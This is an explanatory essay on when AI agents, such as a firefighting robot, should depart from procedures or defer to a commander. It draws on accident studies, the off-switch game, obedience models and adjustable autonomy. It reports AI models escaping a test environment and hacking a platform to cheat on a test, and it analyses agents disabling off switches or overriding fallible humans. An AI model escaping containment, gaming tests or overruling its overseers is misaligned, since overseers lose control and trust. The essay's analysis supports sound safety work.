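If the robot finds the way blocked after its partner has left the building low on air, it should tell the commander, even though the search card lists only the partner as the person to tell.

A departure is a deliberate choice not to follow a procedure that appears to apply. Some departures are easy to justify, but most are harder because the agent can rarely be sure that the procedure doesn't fit, and its partners are still basing their plans on it.

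### Clinging and adapting badly

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts two models of how procedures keep people safe. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, people follow it mostly by matching situations to instructions, and safety improves when more people comply. In the second, a procedure is a resource that can't cover every circumstance, and safety depends on people's skill at judging when and how to adapt it.

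There is good evidence that following procedures is not always enough to get a job done. Workers in a labour dispute can make a job impossible by following every rule. Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to prepare an aeroplane with many faults, and may lack the right parts. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done anyway. A machine could easily run the checklist before landing, but a crew still has to fit it in, because approaches differ in timing and workload.

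A study for an aircraft manufacturer identified pilots' deviation from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that pilots may deviate just as often on flights that end safely, so a count of accidents alone proves little. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Dekker's own main examples, which are accidents too.

In 1998, a Swissair jet crashed near Halifax, Canada, after its pilots smelled burning and then saw smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend fast and dump fuel early so that the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain insisted on working through the smoke checklists and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread, the crew lost control, and all 229 people aboard died. Canadian investigators later concluded that the crew could not have landed in time even if they had headed straight for the airport, so the crash doesn't prove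 that departing from the checklists would have saved anyone. It does show how a checklist can stop fitting the aircraft's situation.

The opposite failure, departing from a procedure that should have been followed, killed two workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, in 1999. The approved process used a tall, narrow column, whose shape kept a chain reaction from starting in the uranium solution. The company had already let workers mix the uranium in steel buckets instead of the approved equipment. To save time, the crew then poured the solution into a wide tank until it held about 16 kilograms of uranium, far above the limit of 2.4 kilograms. A chain reaction began and lasted for about 20 hours. The workers had little training in why the vessel's shape mattered, so they saw the column as just a slow way to do the job.

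Dekker describes a double bind in which people are blamed for being inflexible if they stick to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, and for breaking the rules if they adapt and fail. Punishing departures makes people wait for more evidence before they adapt, even when they may not have time. But if an organisation gives people more freedom without more skill, more of their adaptations will fail.

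### How people get permission to depart

The international collision regulations for ships explicitly address departures from their rules. Most of the rules give ships fixed roles. When two power-driven ships cross, for example, the one with the other on its right must keep out of the way. Rule 2(b) requires mariners to consider special circumstances that may make a departure "necessary to avoid immediate danger". A ship that has a duty to turn right may do something else if there are rocks on that side. The same rule helps when three ships meet, because the steering rules deal with ships in pairs and may require one ship to hold its course for one neighbour and turn away from another at the same time.

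Permission to depart from the rules is narrow because each ship relies on the other to follow them. In 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* approached each other off the coast of Massachusetts, with the *Andrea Doria* in fog. Ships that meet head-on normally both turn right. The *Andrea Doria* turned left to widen the gap, and the *Stockholm* turned right. Each manoeuvre was reasonable on its own, but together they led to a collision that killed 51 people. The officers disagreed about whether the ships had been meeting head-on, and the owners settled before any court had divided the blame.

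Rule 2(a), by contrast, doesn't excuse anyone who neglects an ordinary precaution of good seamanship. Together, the two halves of Rule 2 write Dekker's double bind into law, because a captain can be at fault both for departing from the rules without need and for following them into danger.

A procedure can make this judgement easier by widening the permission in stages, as Rule 17 does. The ship with the right of way must first hold its course and speed. It *may* act once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't giving way, and it *must* act when the two are so close that the other ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. An agent could follow the same pattern on land. The robot might have to wait for its partner's report, be allowed to check on the partner after one missed report, and be required to after two.

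American aviation rules add two useful conditions. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any flight rule, but only as far as the emergency requires, and must report the deviation in writing if the authorities ask.

All of these permissions are for avoiding danger, whereas command by intent also lets people act on an opportunity. The Prussian army developed the approach in the nineteenth century, and American doctrine calls it mission command. The commander sets the purpose and the desired end state and leaves most of the means to the people doing the work, who have a duty to use their initiative within those bounds. They can judge whether a procedure fits by asking whether following it would still bring about the end state.

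Departing from an order while still serving its intent is difficult. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, studied how company commanders responded when the situation changed after they had received an order and its intent. Their decisions matched what their battalion commander wanted only about a third of the time. Since even trained officers from the same units had this difficulty, a crew shouldn't assume that an agent understands the intent just because it can repeat it.

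### A threshold for departing

A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. All the numbers here are invented. Under its card, the robot searches the right wing by going down the main corridor. It has some evidence that the corridor is impassable further on, and it could go round by an outside staircase instead. Let

- *p* be the chance that the procedure doesn't fit, here because the corridor is impassable;
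- *L* be the loss from following the procedure when it doesn't fit;
- *E* be the loss from departing when the procedure does fit;
- *K* be the cost of surprising teammates, which the team pays whenever the robot departs.

Following the procedure loses *pL* on average. Departing loses (1 − *p*)*E* + *K*. The robot should therefore depart when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*E* + *K*, which simplifies to

*p* > (*K* + *E*) / (*L* + *E*).

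Suppose going down an impassable corridor wastes 20 minutes, an unnecessary detour wastes 6, and the firefighter wastes 4 looking for a robot that isn't where it should be. The robot should depart from the procedure only if the probability that the corridor is impassable is above 10/26, or 0.38. If the robot announces "Corridor may be blocked, using the outside stairs", the firefighter loses only a minute adjusting, and the threshold falls to 7/26, or 0.27. So an announcement can justify a departure that would be a mistake if the robot made it silently. If surprising the team wastes as much time as following a bad procedure (*K* = *L*), the robot should never depart, however sure it is that the corridor is impassable.

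An announcement lowers *K* only if the partners can make sense of it. In 1949, a crew of firefighters in Mann Gulch, Montana, was fleeing a wildfire up a steep, grassy slope. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire ahead of them, stepped into the burnt patch and called on the others to join him. None of them did, because they had never seen an escape fire and Dodge could not explain it in a few shouted words. Dodge survived in the burnt patch, two men outran the wildfire, and thirteen died. Dekker uses Mann Gulch as an example of clinging, since the men who died had kept to the rule about carrying their tools everywhere, but it also shows that a good departure may not help partners who don't understand it.

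The formula so far applies only if departing always works when the procedure doesn't fit. If departing instead works with probability *s* in those cases, and the team suffers the full loss *L* when it fails, the threshold becomes (*K* + *E*) / (*sL* + *E*).

| Chance that the departure works | Threshold if silent | Threshold if announced |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.44 |

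This is a numerical version of Dekker's argument for training. An agent that is bad at improvising should stick to the procedure even when the procedure is probably wrong, and practice at adapting makes it reasonable to depart sooner.

### What if the estimate is wrong?

The formula is only as good as the agent's estimate of *p*, and there are several ways to get that wrong.

The most familiar mistake is to forget how rarely procedures fail. Suppose the corridor is impassable in one search out of 20. The robot's sensors raise an alarm in 90% of those searches, but also in 10% of the searches where the corridor is clear. After an alarm, the chance that the corridor is impassable is 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or 32%. That is between the two thresholds, so the robot should depart from the card if it can announce the change and follow the card if it can't. A robot that treated the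 sensors' 90% detection rate as the chance of a blockage would detour without announcing it after every alarm. It would lose 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 6.4 for following the card and 5.1 for an announced detour.

An estimate can also be right on average and still be useless. A robot that always put *p* at 5% would be perfectly calibrated over many searches but would have no basis for deciding when to depart. Mirsky and colleagues make a related distinction between the confidence an agent expresses and its ability to tell its correct judgements from its incorrect ones, and the agent needs that ability to decide when to depart.

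Adding agents makes false departures more common. If five robots each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, and any robot may act on its own alarm, there is a 41% chance that at least one will leave a good procedure. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If there is time, a team can reduce the risk by having agents compare their evidence before one departs.

The agent may also have time to ask. In the example, asking someone who knows the building is better than both alternatives if the answer arrives within about five minutes. Mirsky and colleagues warn that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. The agent also has to allow for actions already under way, since a robot halfway across a weak floor can't safely stand still while it waits for a reply.

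### How can a machine notice that the procedure doesn't fit?

Novelty detection is the simplest approach. The program measures how much the current situation differs from the ones it trained on and raises an alarm if the difference is large. This can fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019), networks trained on small photographs of things like aeroplanes and dogs assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they had trained on.

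The robot needs to notice when the procedure isn't having its expected effect, and even a perfect novelty detector wouldn't reliably show this. It would flag a building with purple walls, where the search card still works. It would miss a familiar event such as a partner leaving with low air, after which the line about telling the partner no longer works. Progress checks were added to the simulated pilot TacAir-Soar to detect when a procedure wasn't having its expected effect.

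Goal reasoning builds a whole method on such checks. The agent predicts what should happen as it carries out a plan, and works through four steps when something else happens:

1. It notices the discrepancy. The partner should have acknowledged the report within a minute and hasn't.
2. It looks for an explanation. The radio may have failed, or the partner may have left the building.
3. It forms a new goal that suits the explanation, such as getting the report to the commander.
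4. It decides how the new goal ranks against the ones it already has.

How the robot should respond to the silence depends on what caused it. If the radio has failed, the robot might go to the firefighter to deliver its report, but that would be pointless if the firefighter is outside.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes tests of ARTUE, an agent of this kind. ARTUE performed well in scenarios with unexpected events, and the tests showed that each component contributed to the result. This is good evidence that explaining a surprise helps more than only replanning after it. But the method relies on designers to supply much of the knowledge that links explanations to goals, and the tests didn't measure how human teammates would cope with an agent that changed its goals. In a crew, the commander's intent would have to limit which new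 goals the agent may adopt.

A procedure can include its own exceptions if it is written as defeasible rules. A defeasible rule normally holds, but the program withdraws the rule's conclusion when it learns of an exception. For example, an agent normally reports a blockage to its partner, but if the partner has left the building, it reports to the commander. Ranking rules, as described earlier, resolves conflicts between them, but an exception can also cancel a rule that doesn't conflict with any other. People can read the rules and trace each departure to the exception that caused it. However, somebody has to think of the exceptions in advance, and procedures fail to cover some situations because nobody foresaw them.

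The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dog training. The owner decides when to cross the road, but the dog refuses to step out in front of a car. This works so well partly because waiting at the kerb loses only a few seconds, the owner feels the refusal at once through the harness, and stepping out could be fatal. If *E* and *K* are each 1 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 0.2%, so the dog should refuse on even a slight suspicion of danger. An agent that disobeys by stopping can use a much lower threshold than one that disobeys by doing something else.

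Briggs and Scheutz (2015) demonstrated a robot with a similar ability in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"*. A person told a small humanoid robot on a table to walk forward, and it refused because there was no support ahead. When the person promised to catch it, the robot walked off the edge. This was a demonstration, not a measured trial, but it shows why an agent should give its reason when it refuses. The robot's reason let the person see what information it was missing. Refusing an order also raises questions about authority, which the next section discusses.

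### Should an agent have rules or reasons?

A language-model agent doesn't need a list of exceptions, since it can read the procedure, the intent and the situation and judge for itself whether they fit. AI companies now try to decide in advance how far the agent should act on that judgment. Two documents from 2026 seem to differ on this.

Microsoft published the first draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation on 14 September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Microsoft intends the 37-page code to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so nobody can yet judge it by how a model behaves.

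Microsoft's AI code of conduct takes priority over users' preferences and over any task. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), lists cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and deepfakes among the code's absolute prohibitions. Models also may not use deception, collusion or other means to escape the control of the people authorised to direct them or switch them off. The rule most directly relevant to departures is that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

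An incident two months earlier shows the purpose of such a line. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes the incident and adds that Microsoft didn't mention it specifically. The models treated a boundary as an obstacle to their goal. An agent that uses goal reasoning without limits is prone to the same mistake, because it treats a locked door and a blocked corridor the same way, as discrepancies in its plan.

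Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does contain. It argues that rules can't anticipate every situation and can lead to bad outcomes when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. This is close to Dekker's second model. Tokaimura supports this approach, because workers who understood the reason for the narrow column would have had grounds to keep using it.

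The two documents are more similar than this suggests. Anthropic also has a short list of absolute prohibitions, and its constitution says it is better for Claude to report that it can't do a task as specified than to subvert a safeguard. Both companies in effect treat safeguards differently from ordinary working instructions. They differ mainly in how much they trust the model to judge the cases in between.

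Whether failing the task is the right response depends mostly on how much harm the failure would do. If a support agent stops and hands the customer to a colleague, the customer waits a few minutes. If a search robot stops in a wing that nobody else can reach, stopping may do as much harm as following the wrong procedure. For a crew, it seems sensible to make a few limits absolute, such as never disabling a partner's alarm or entering an area that the commander has closed. The agent can then use judgement about the rest of the card, such as the order of rooms or whom to tell about a blockage. Somebody has to mark which lines are absolute, since "report each room" and "leave when the alarm sounds" look equally firm on paper.

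Judgement is only useful if training can produce it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

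That work supports teaching reasons rather than drilling correct answers, at least for ethical conduct, but none of it tested whether a model can recognise that a rescue procedure doesn't fit. Anthropic's interpretability team also reports, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

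A crew should test its agent on cases where the crew's own procedures don't fit the situation and on cases where they only seem not to, for instance because following them is slow or a bystander insists that they don't apply. An agent that does well only on the first kind may be too ready to depart from procedure.

### Changing the procedure afterwards

Departing from the procedure affects one case and may have to happen within seconds, while changing it affects every later case and can usually wait until the mission is over. An agent that may depart from the procedure on its own authority therefore shouldn't automatically be free to change it. The robot departs from the procedure if it takes the outside stairs once, but if it starts using them on every search, it has changed the procedure without telling anyone.

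People also move away from written rules in small steps, as Dekker describes. Rules written for the worst case feel excessive on an ordinary day, and time saved is easier to measure than safety lost. Each success makes the new way look normal, so the next step seems just as small. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* counts this drift into failure as a large part of the remaining risk in aerospace, which is otherwise very safe. Tokaimura fits the pattern, since workers departed from the procedure first by using buckets and later by using the tank.

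A shortcut's past success is weak evidence that it is safe. One that ends in disaster one time in 50 still has a 67% chance of working 20 times in a row. Learning agents could adopt unsafe shortcuts faster than people, because their makers could copy one agent's new habit to every robot overnight.

Organisations can also change procedures too quickly after something goes wrong. After American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, headquarters in Europe sent out documents several inches thick to guarantee that it would never happen again. *Adaptation failures that cause error in technical organizations*, a 2001 study of why adapting to past errors had not prevented new ones, traces most of its cases to earlier adaptations that had been too rapid and definitive.

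Dekker advises monitoring the gap between procedure and practice and finding out why it exists before trying to close it. Agents could make this much easier, because they can record every departure along with what they observed, what they expected and what happened next. If robots at six stations keep departing from the card at the same line, the line is probably wrong, but if only one does, a sensor may be faulty. The agent can draft a new line, but the people responsible for the procedure should decide on it, try it in drills and introduce it to people and agents at the same time. The record also has to include cases where the agent considered departing and didn't, or reviewers will repeat the mistake of learning only from the cases that stood out.

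In co-learning, people and agents adapt to each other over repeated work. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates this for a person and an agent who plan a military strike together. The agent's authority grows with trust and shared understanding of the situation, and shrinks as the environment becomes more uncertain. In the simulation, authority rose slowly for the first half hour, then dropped abruptly when trust collapsed. This result illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it, because all the numbers are assumptions and no people took part. One difficulty is that procedures are also least likely to fit when conditions are uncertain, so a team that takes authority away from the agent then needs a person who is ready to make the decision instead.

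Tests with people have given more mixed results. Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment with a simulated search-and-rescue robot in which structured co-learning helped people understand their partner but didn't necessarily improve the team's performance. Part of the difficulty is that feedback is ambiguous. A commander who tells the robot "Don't do that again" after the detour might be objecting to the outside stairs, to the robot's guess about the corridor, or to its having left the card at all. Mirsky and colleagues warn against treating such signals as interchangeable. If the commander objected only to the stairs but the robot concludes that it shouldn't have left the card, it will follow the card too rigidly next time. The robot should therefore ask what the commander meant during the debrief, when a question is very little burden.

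## When should the agent defer to its commander?

An agent that doubts a written procedure often has to judge for itself whether the procedure fits the situation. If it doubts an order, it can tell the commander, who may explain the order or withdraw it.

An agent defers when it follows the commander's decision instead of its own, even if it has objected. For example, the robot that heard a faint sound from the right wing would report it but still go left as ordered. It is less obvious why the robot should obey when its own estimate favours the right, or whether it should ever refuse.

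### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies deference with a simple model. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the search robot reaches a closed fire door. Opening it is worth +10 if that lets someone out and −10 if it only feeds air to the fire. The robot estimates a 60% chance that opening the door is right. These numbers are invented. Opening the door at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and leaving it shut is worth 0. If the robot asks a commander who always judges correctly, it opens the door only when that helps, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

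Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if the probability that it is good is very high. This is because the human's choice gives the robot useful information, and in this version of the game the robot loses nothing by waiting for it.

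Real commanders make mistakes. If the commander gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

| Commander's error rate | Open at once | Leave shut | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Deferring is better than acting as long as the commander is wrong less than 40% of the time, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. More generally, if the robot is right with probability *q* and the commander is wrong with probability *e*, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 10*e*, so deferring is better when *e* < 1 − *q*. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should therefore defer to anyone less likely to be wrong than it is.

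Delay makes deferring less attractive. If waiting for an answer loses *d* points, the condition for deferring becomes *e* < 1 − *q* − *d*/10. If the delay loses 1 point, the commander's error rate has to be below 30%. If it loses 4 points, deferring even to a perfect commander is no better than acting at once.

Unequal stakes can matter more than how often the robot or the commander is wrong. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it should open the door. Opening it correctly gains 10 points, opening it wrongly loses 100 because a crew is standing in the path of the fire, and leaving it shut scores 0. Opening the door then scores −1 on average. Deferring to a commander who is wrong 15% of the time scores about 6, even though the commander is wrong more often than the robot.

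The model in the paper also lets the human's error rate depend on the stakes. The human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β at 5, the human gets a 10-point decision wrong 12% of the time and a 1-point decision wrong 45% of the time. If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

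σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*.

Here *S* measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choices carry information, and the second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it has little doubt about what to do and the toddler's choices carry almost no information.

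Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of what people want, because it then couldn't choose a sensible action to propose. The loss grows with the number of possible actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, since a robot that is too certain has less reason to accept correction from a fallible human, while one that is too uncertain is inefficient.

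The game covers a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of new information. If there were another source, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and deciding for itself. The game also models uncertainty about what the human wants, whereas a search robot mostly knows what its commander wants and is unsure about the fire. The arithmetic is the same, but it supports deference only if the commander has useful information, and a commander who can't see the door or the smoke may be guessing.

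### Can an agent do better by disobeying?

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the human responds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reverses these roles, so that the human gives an order and the robot decides whether to follow it.

In one model, the robot treats each order as evidence of what the human cares about. It estimates how much weight the human gives to each feature of an outcome, such as speed or safety, and then takes the action that scores best on those estimates. After enough orders, it can recognise one that doesn't serve the human's preferences and choose an action that serves them better.

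They prove that if the robot's model is right, this approach does at least as well as blind obedience, and does better if the human sometimes errs. All of the gain comes from disobedience, because a robot that always obeys can do only as well as the person giving the orders. In the long run, the robot follows an order only if that order is the best one. When the human errs more often, the robot has more room to improve on the orders, but it learns more slowly because they are less reliable evidence.

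This benefit can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did less harm. Robots with these extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

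Suppose the robot's model covers search speed and danger to people, but not keeping corridors clear for hoses. Out of 100 orders, 15 look wrong to the robot. Five are real mistakes, and the other ten send it the long way round to leave room for a hose crew. If it overrides all 15, it corrects five mistakes and creates ten new ones. If its model also covered hose access, it could override only the five mistaken orders.

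Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect gaps in its model. The robot obeys every order in a first batch and checks whether each would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model can represent. If the orders often fail this check, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, a robot that used its first ten orders for this check did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

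No people took part in these tests, and the simulated human's mistakes followed a simple formula. Real commanders can also make consistent mistakes, such as always underestimating how fast smoke spreads. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### The case for a fixed rule

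Both models require an estimate of how often the human is wrong, which is hard for an agent to get. The most obvious evidence is the human disagreeing with the agent, but the agent may be the one that is wrong.

Suppose the robot is wrong in 20% of yes-or-no decisions and the commander in 10%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree 26% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). A robot that counts every disagreement as the commander's mistake will estimate the commander's error rate at 26% instead of 10%. Even if it correctly estimates its own at 20%, it will stop deferring to someone who is wrong half as often as it is.

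Overconfidence has the same effect, so the agents that most need correction are likely to accept it least often. For example, an agent that is right 70% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95% will override a commander who is right 90% of the time, when it should defer.

This is a good argument for making deference a fixed rule instead of having the agent decide whether to defer on each order. The commander and the rest of the crew can also plan around a fixed rule, because they know the robot will be where the commander sent it.

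A fixed rule gives up the gains that Milli and colleagues describe, and in its simplest form it would make the car obey the toddler. But the people who run the crew can write exceptions in advance. These should depend on things the agent can observe, such as a dead radio or a missing floor, not on its opinion of the commander's competence. As with departures from a procedure, the agent needs less evidence to stop than to do something else.

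### Ask, wait, act or buy time

A rule to defer to the commander is incomplete, because the commander may not answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) criticises earlier methods for making one rigid choice between acting alone and handing over the decision. If an agent hands over a decision and waits indefinitely, everyone who depends on that decision has to wait too.

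One proposal is for the agent to plan a sequence of moves, called a transfer-of-control strategy. A means that the agent may decide, H means that the human may decide, and D means that the agent changes the team's arrangements to gain time. In the strategy HDA, for example, the agent asks the human, delays the joint task if no answer comes, and finally decides for itself.

In the fire door example, suppose the commander is wrong 10% of the time, so an answer is worth 5 points. The commander has a 70% chance of answering within a minute, and the robot loses 1 point by waiting that long. The robot can also ask the hose crew to hold off, losing another half a point but raising the chance of an answer to 90%.

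| Strategy | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door at once (A) | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2.0 |
| Ask, then open if nobody answers (HA) | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 | 3.1 |
| Ask, buy time, then open if nobody answers (HDA) | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 − 1.5 | 3.2 |

Gaining time is only just worthwhile in this case. If the hose crew lost a full point because of the delay, the robot would do better to ask and then act.

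Sometimes a robot that gets no answer should not act. If the penalty for wrongly opening the door were 20 points instead of 10, acting alone would be worth −2 points, so the robot should leave the door shut. For each kind of decision, designers have to choose what the robot does when it gets no answer, and the crew has to know what they chose. Otherwise, a commander who expects the robot to wait may spend a few minutes considering the question while the robot opens the door.

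Scerri and colleagues tested their approach in their own office. In a system called Electric Elves, each researcher had a software agent, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found speakers. An early version with rigid rules failed badly. One agent cancelled the weekly research meeting because its user hadn't answered in time, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

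The later version planned its transfers of control in advance and weighed the inconvenience to everyone involved. It made thousands of these decisions over more than six months, and the researchers judged them consistently sensible. However, the researchers had built the system and were also its users, and mistakes such as a badly timed lunch order do little harm.

Users sometimes wanted to be sure that a particular decision would come to them, whatever the program calculated, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid or require certain actions. In separate experiments, the researchers also found that agents made more decisions alone when the penalty for changing the team's plans was very low or very high than when it was moderate. A designer therefore can't assume that reducing the penalty for delays will lead an agent to hand over more decisions.

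Mirsky and colleagues argue that today's language-model agents could use the same methods, but would have to factor in whether an action is reversible, what they have permission to do, and whether anyone is available to answer. They add that an agent trying to earn more autonomy should still respect the limits its user has chosen.

### Learning when to defer from records

If an organisation has records of past decisions, it can train a program to pass on the cases that a person handles better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called this "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). The training data must contain the facts of each case, the correct answer and the answer a person gave. For a given case, the best rule is to defer if

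the person's chance of being right − the cost of asking > the program's chance of being right.

Suppose the robot takes 100 pictures, 70 in clear air and 30 in smoke, and has to report whether each one shows a person. The robot is right on 95% of the clear pictures and 60% of the smoky ones, while an operator is right on 90% of the clear pictures and 85% of the smoky ones. The robot alone would average 84.5 correct answers and the operator alone 88.5. If the robot judges the clear pictures and passes the smoky ones to the operator, together they would average 92.

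A robot should not hand its operator every case it is unsure about. If the robot is right on 60% of its heat-sensor images and the operator is right on only 50%, the robot should keep those images despite its doubts.

The method partly addresses the argument for a fixed rule, because it estimates human error from recorded outcomes rather than from the agent's own disagreements with the human. But the records have to match the present situation. An operator may do worse when tired, or perform differently when given only the hardest images instead of all of them. Commanders also make many decisions for which nobody learns the right answer. The method is therefore much better suited to frequent decisions with clear outcomes, such as interpreting images, than to a single order at a fire.

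### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. The two units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

A controller working alone in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed that crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions and repeated his order. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo jet's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

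The main danger was that one crew would follow TCAS while the other followed the controller. If both had followed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. If neither had, the controller's order would probably have separated them, since only the passenger jet would have descended. The crews therefore needed a shared convention about which to obey. The off-switch calculation misses this danger, because each crew would consider only whether the controller or TCAS was more likely to be right.

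The existing rules didn't make clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. German investigators found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the passenger jet's manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had already narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while its TCAS was instructing it to climb.

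In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilots tell the controller they are following it, and the controller then stops trying to change their flight path until the conflict is over. TCAS suits this role because its information is only about a second old and it can coordinate both aircraft faster than a controller talking to one crew at a time.

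It may be best for people to follow a machine when the decision is narrow and urgent and everyone knows when the machine's authority begins and ends. Under that rule, no one has to estimate within seconds how reliable the controller is.

### Taking control at the last moment

TCAS gives its instructions to a pilot, but the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter takes over the controls. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and it is almost too late to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

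Its designers ranked three aims in order of priority: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a system that interfered with low flying.

The US Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014 and had credited it with saving more than ten pilots by the early 2020s. These counts come from the organisations that built and bought the system, but flight recordings make it fairly easy to tell whether an aircraft was about to crash. In one 2016 case, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up.

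Waiting until the last safe moment also gives the system much better evidence that the pilot needs help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pilot is unconscious or disoriented in one steep dive out of 10,000. A system that took over at the start of every dive would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000. But if unimpaired pilots would continue to the last safe moment in only one dive out of 100,000, a pilot who does so has a 91% chance of needing help.

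Ground-collision avoidance works under conditions that other agents rarely have. The terrain is fixed and mapped, pilots almost never intend to fly into it, and the system needs control for only a few seconds. A robot that overrides a commander because it expects a different search plan to work better has much weaker evidence for doing so, and could affect the rest of the mission. The record of ground-collision avoidance supports a few narrow takeovers that people have agreed to and tested in advance, but not a general right to overrule a commander who seems to be making a mistake.

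### What does an order cover?

An agent can also exceed its authority while trying to obey. The order "Search the right wing" clearly allows a robot to open unlocked doors, and probably to push a chair aside. It may not allow the robot to break a window, which could feed air to the fire. It certainly doesn't allow the robot to silence a firefighter's alarm that is interfering with the robot's microphones.

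Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant organising someone's busy week. It can probably move a routine appointment without asking, but perhaps shouldn't cancel an important meeting. Asking about everything would make it hardly any use, but it will eventually do something its user never agreed to if it never asks.

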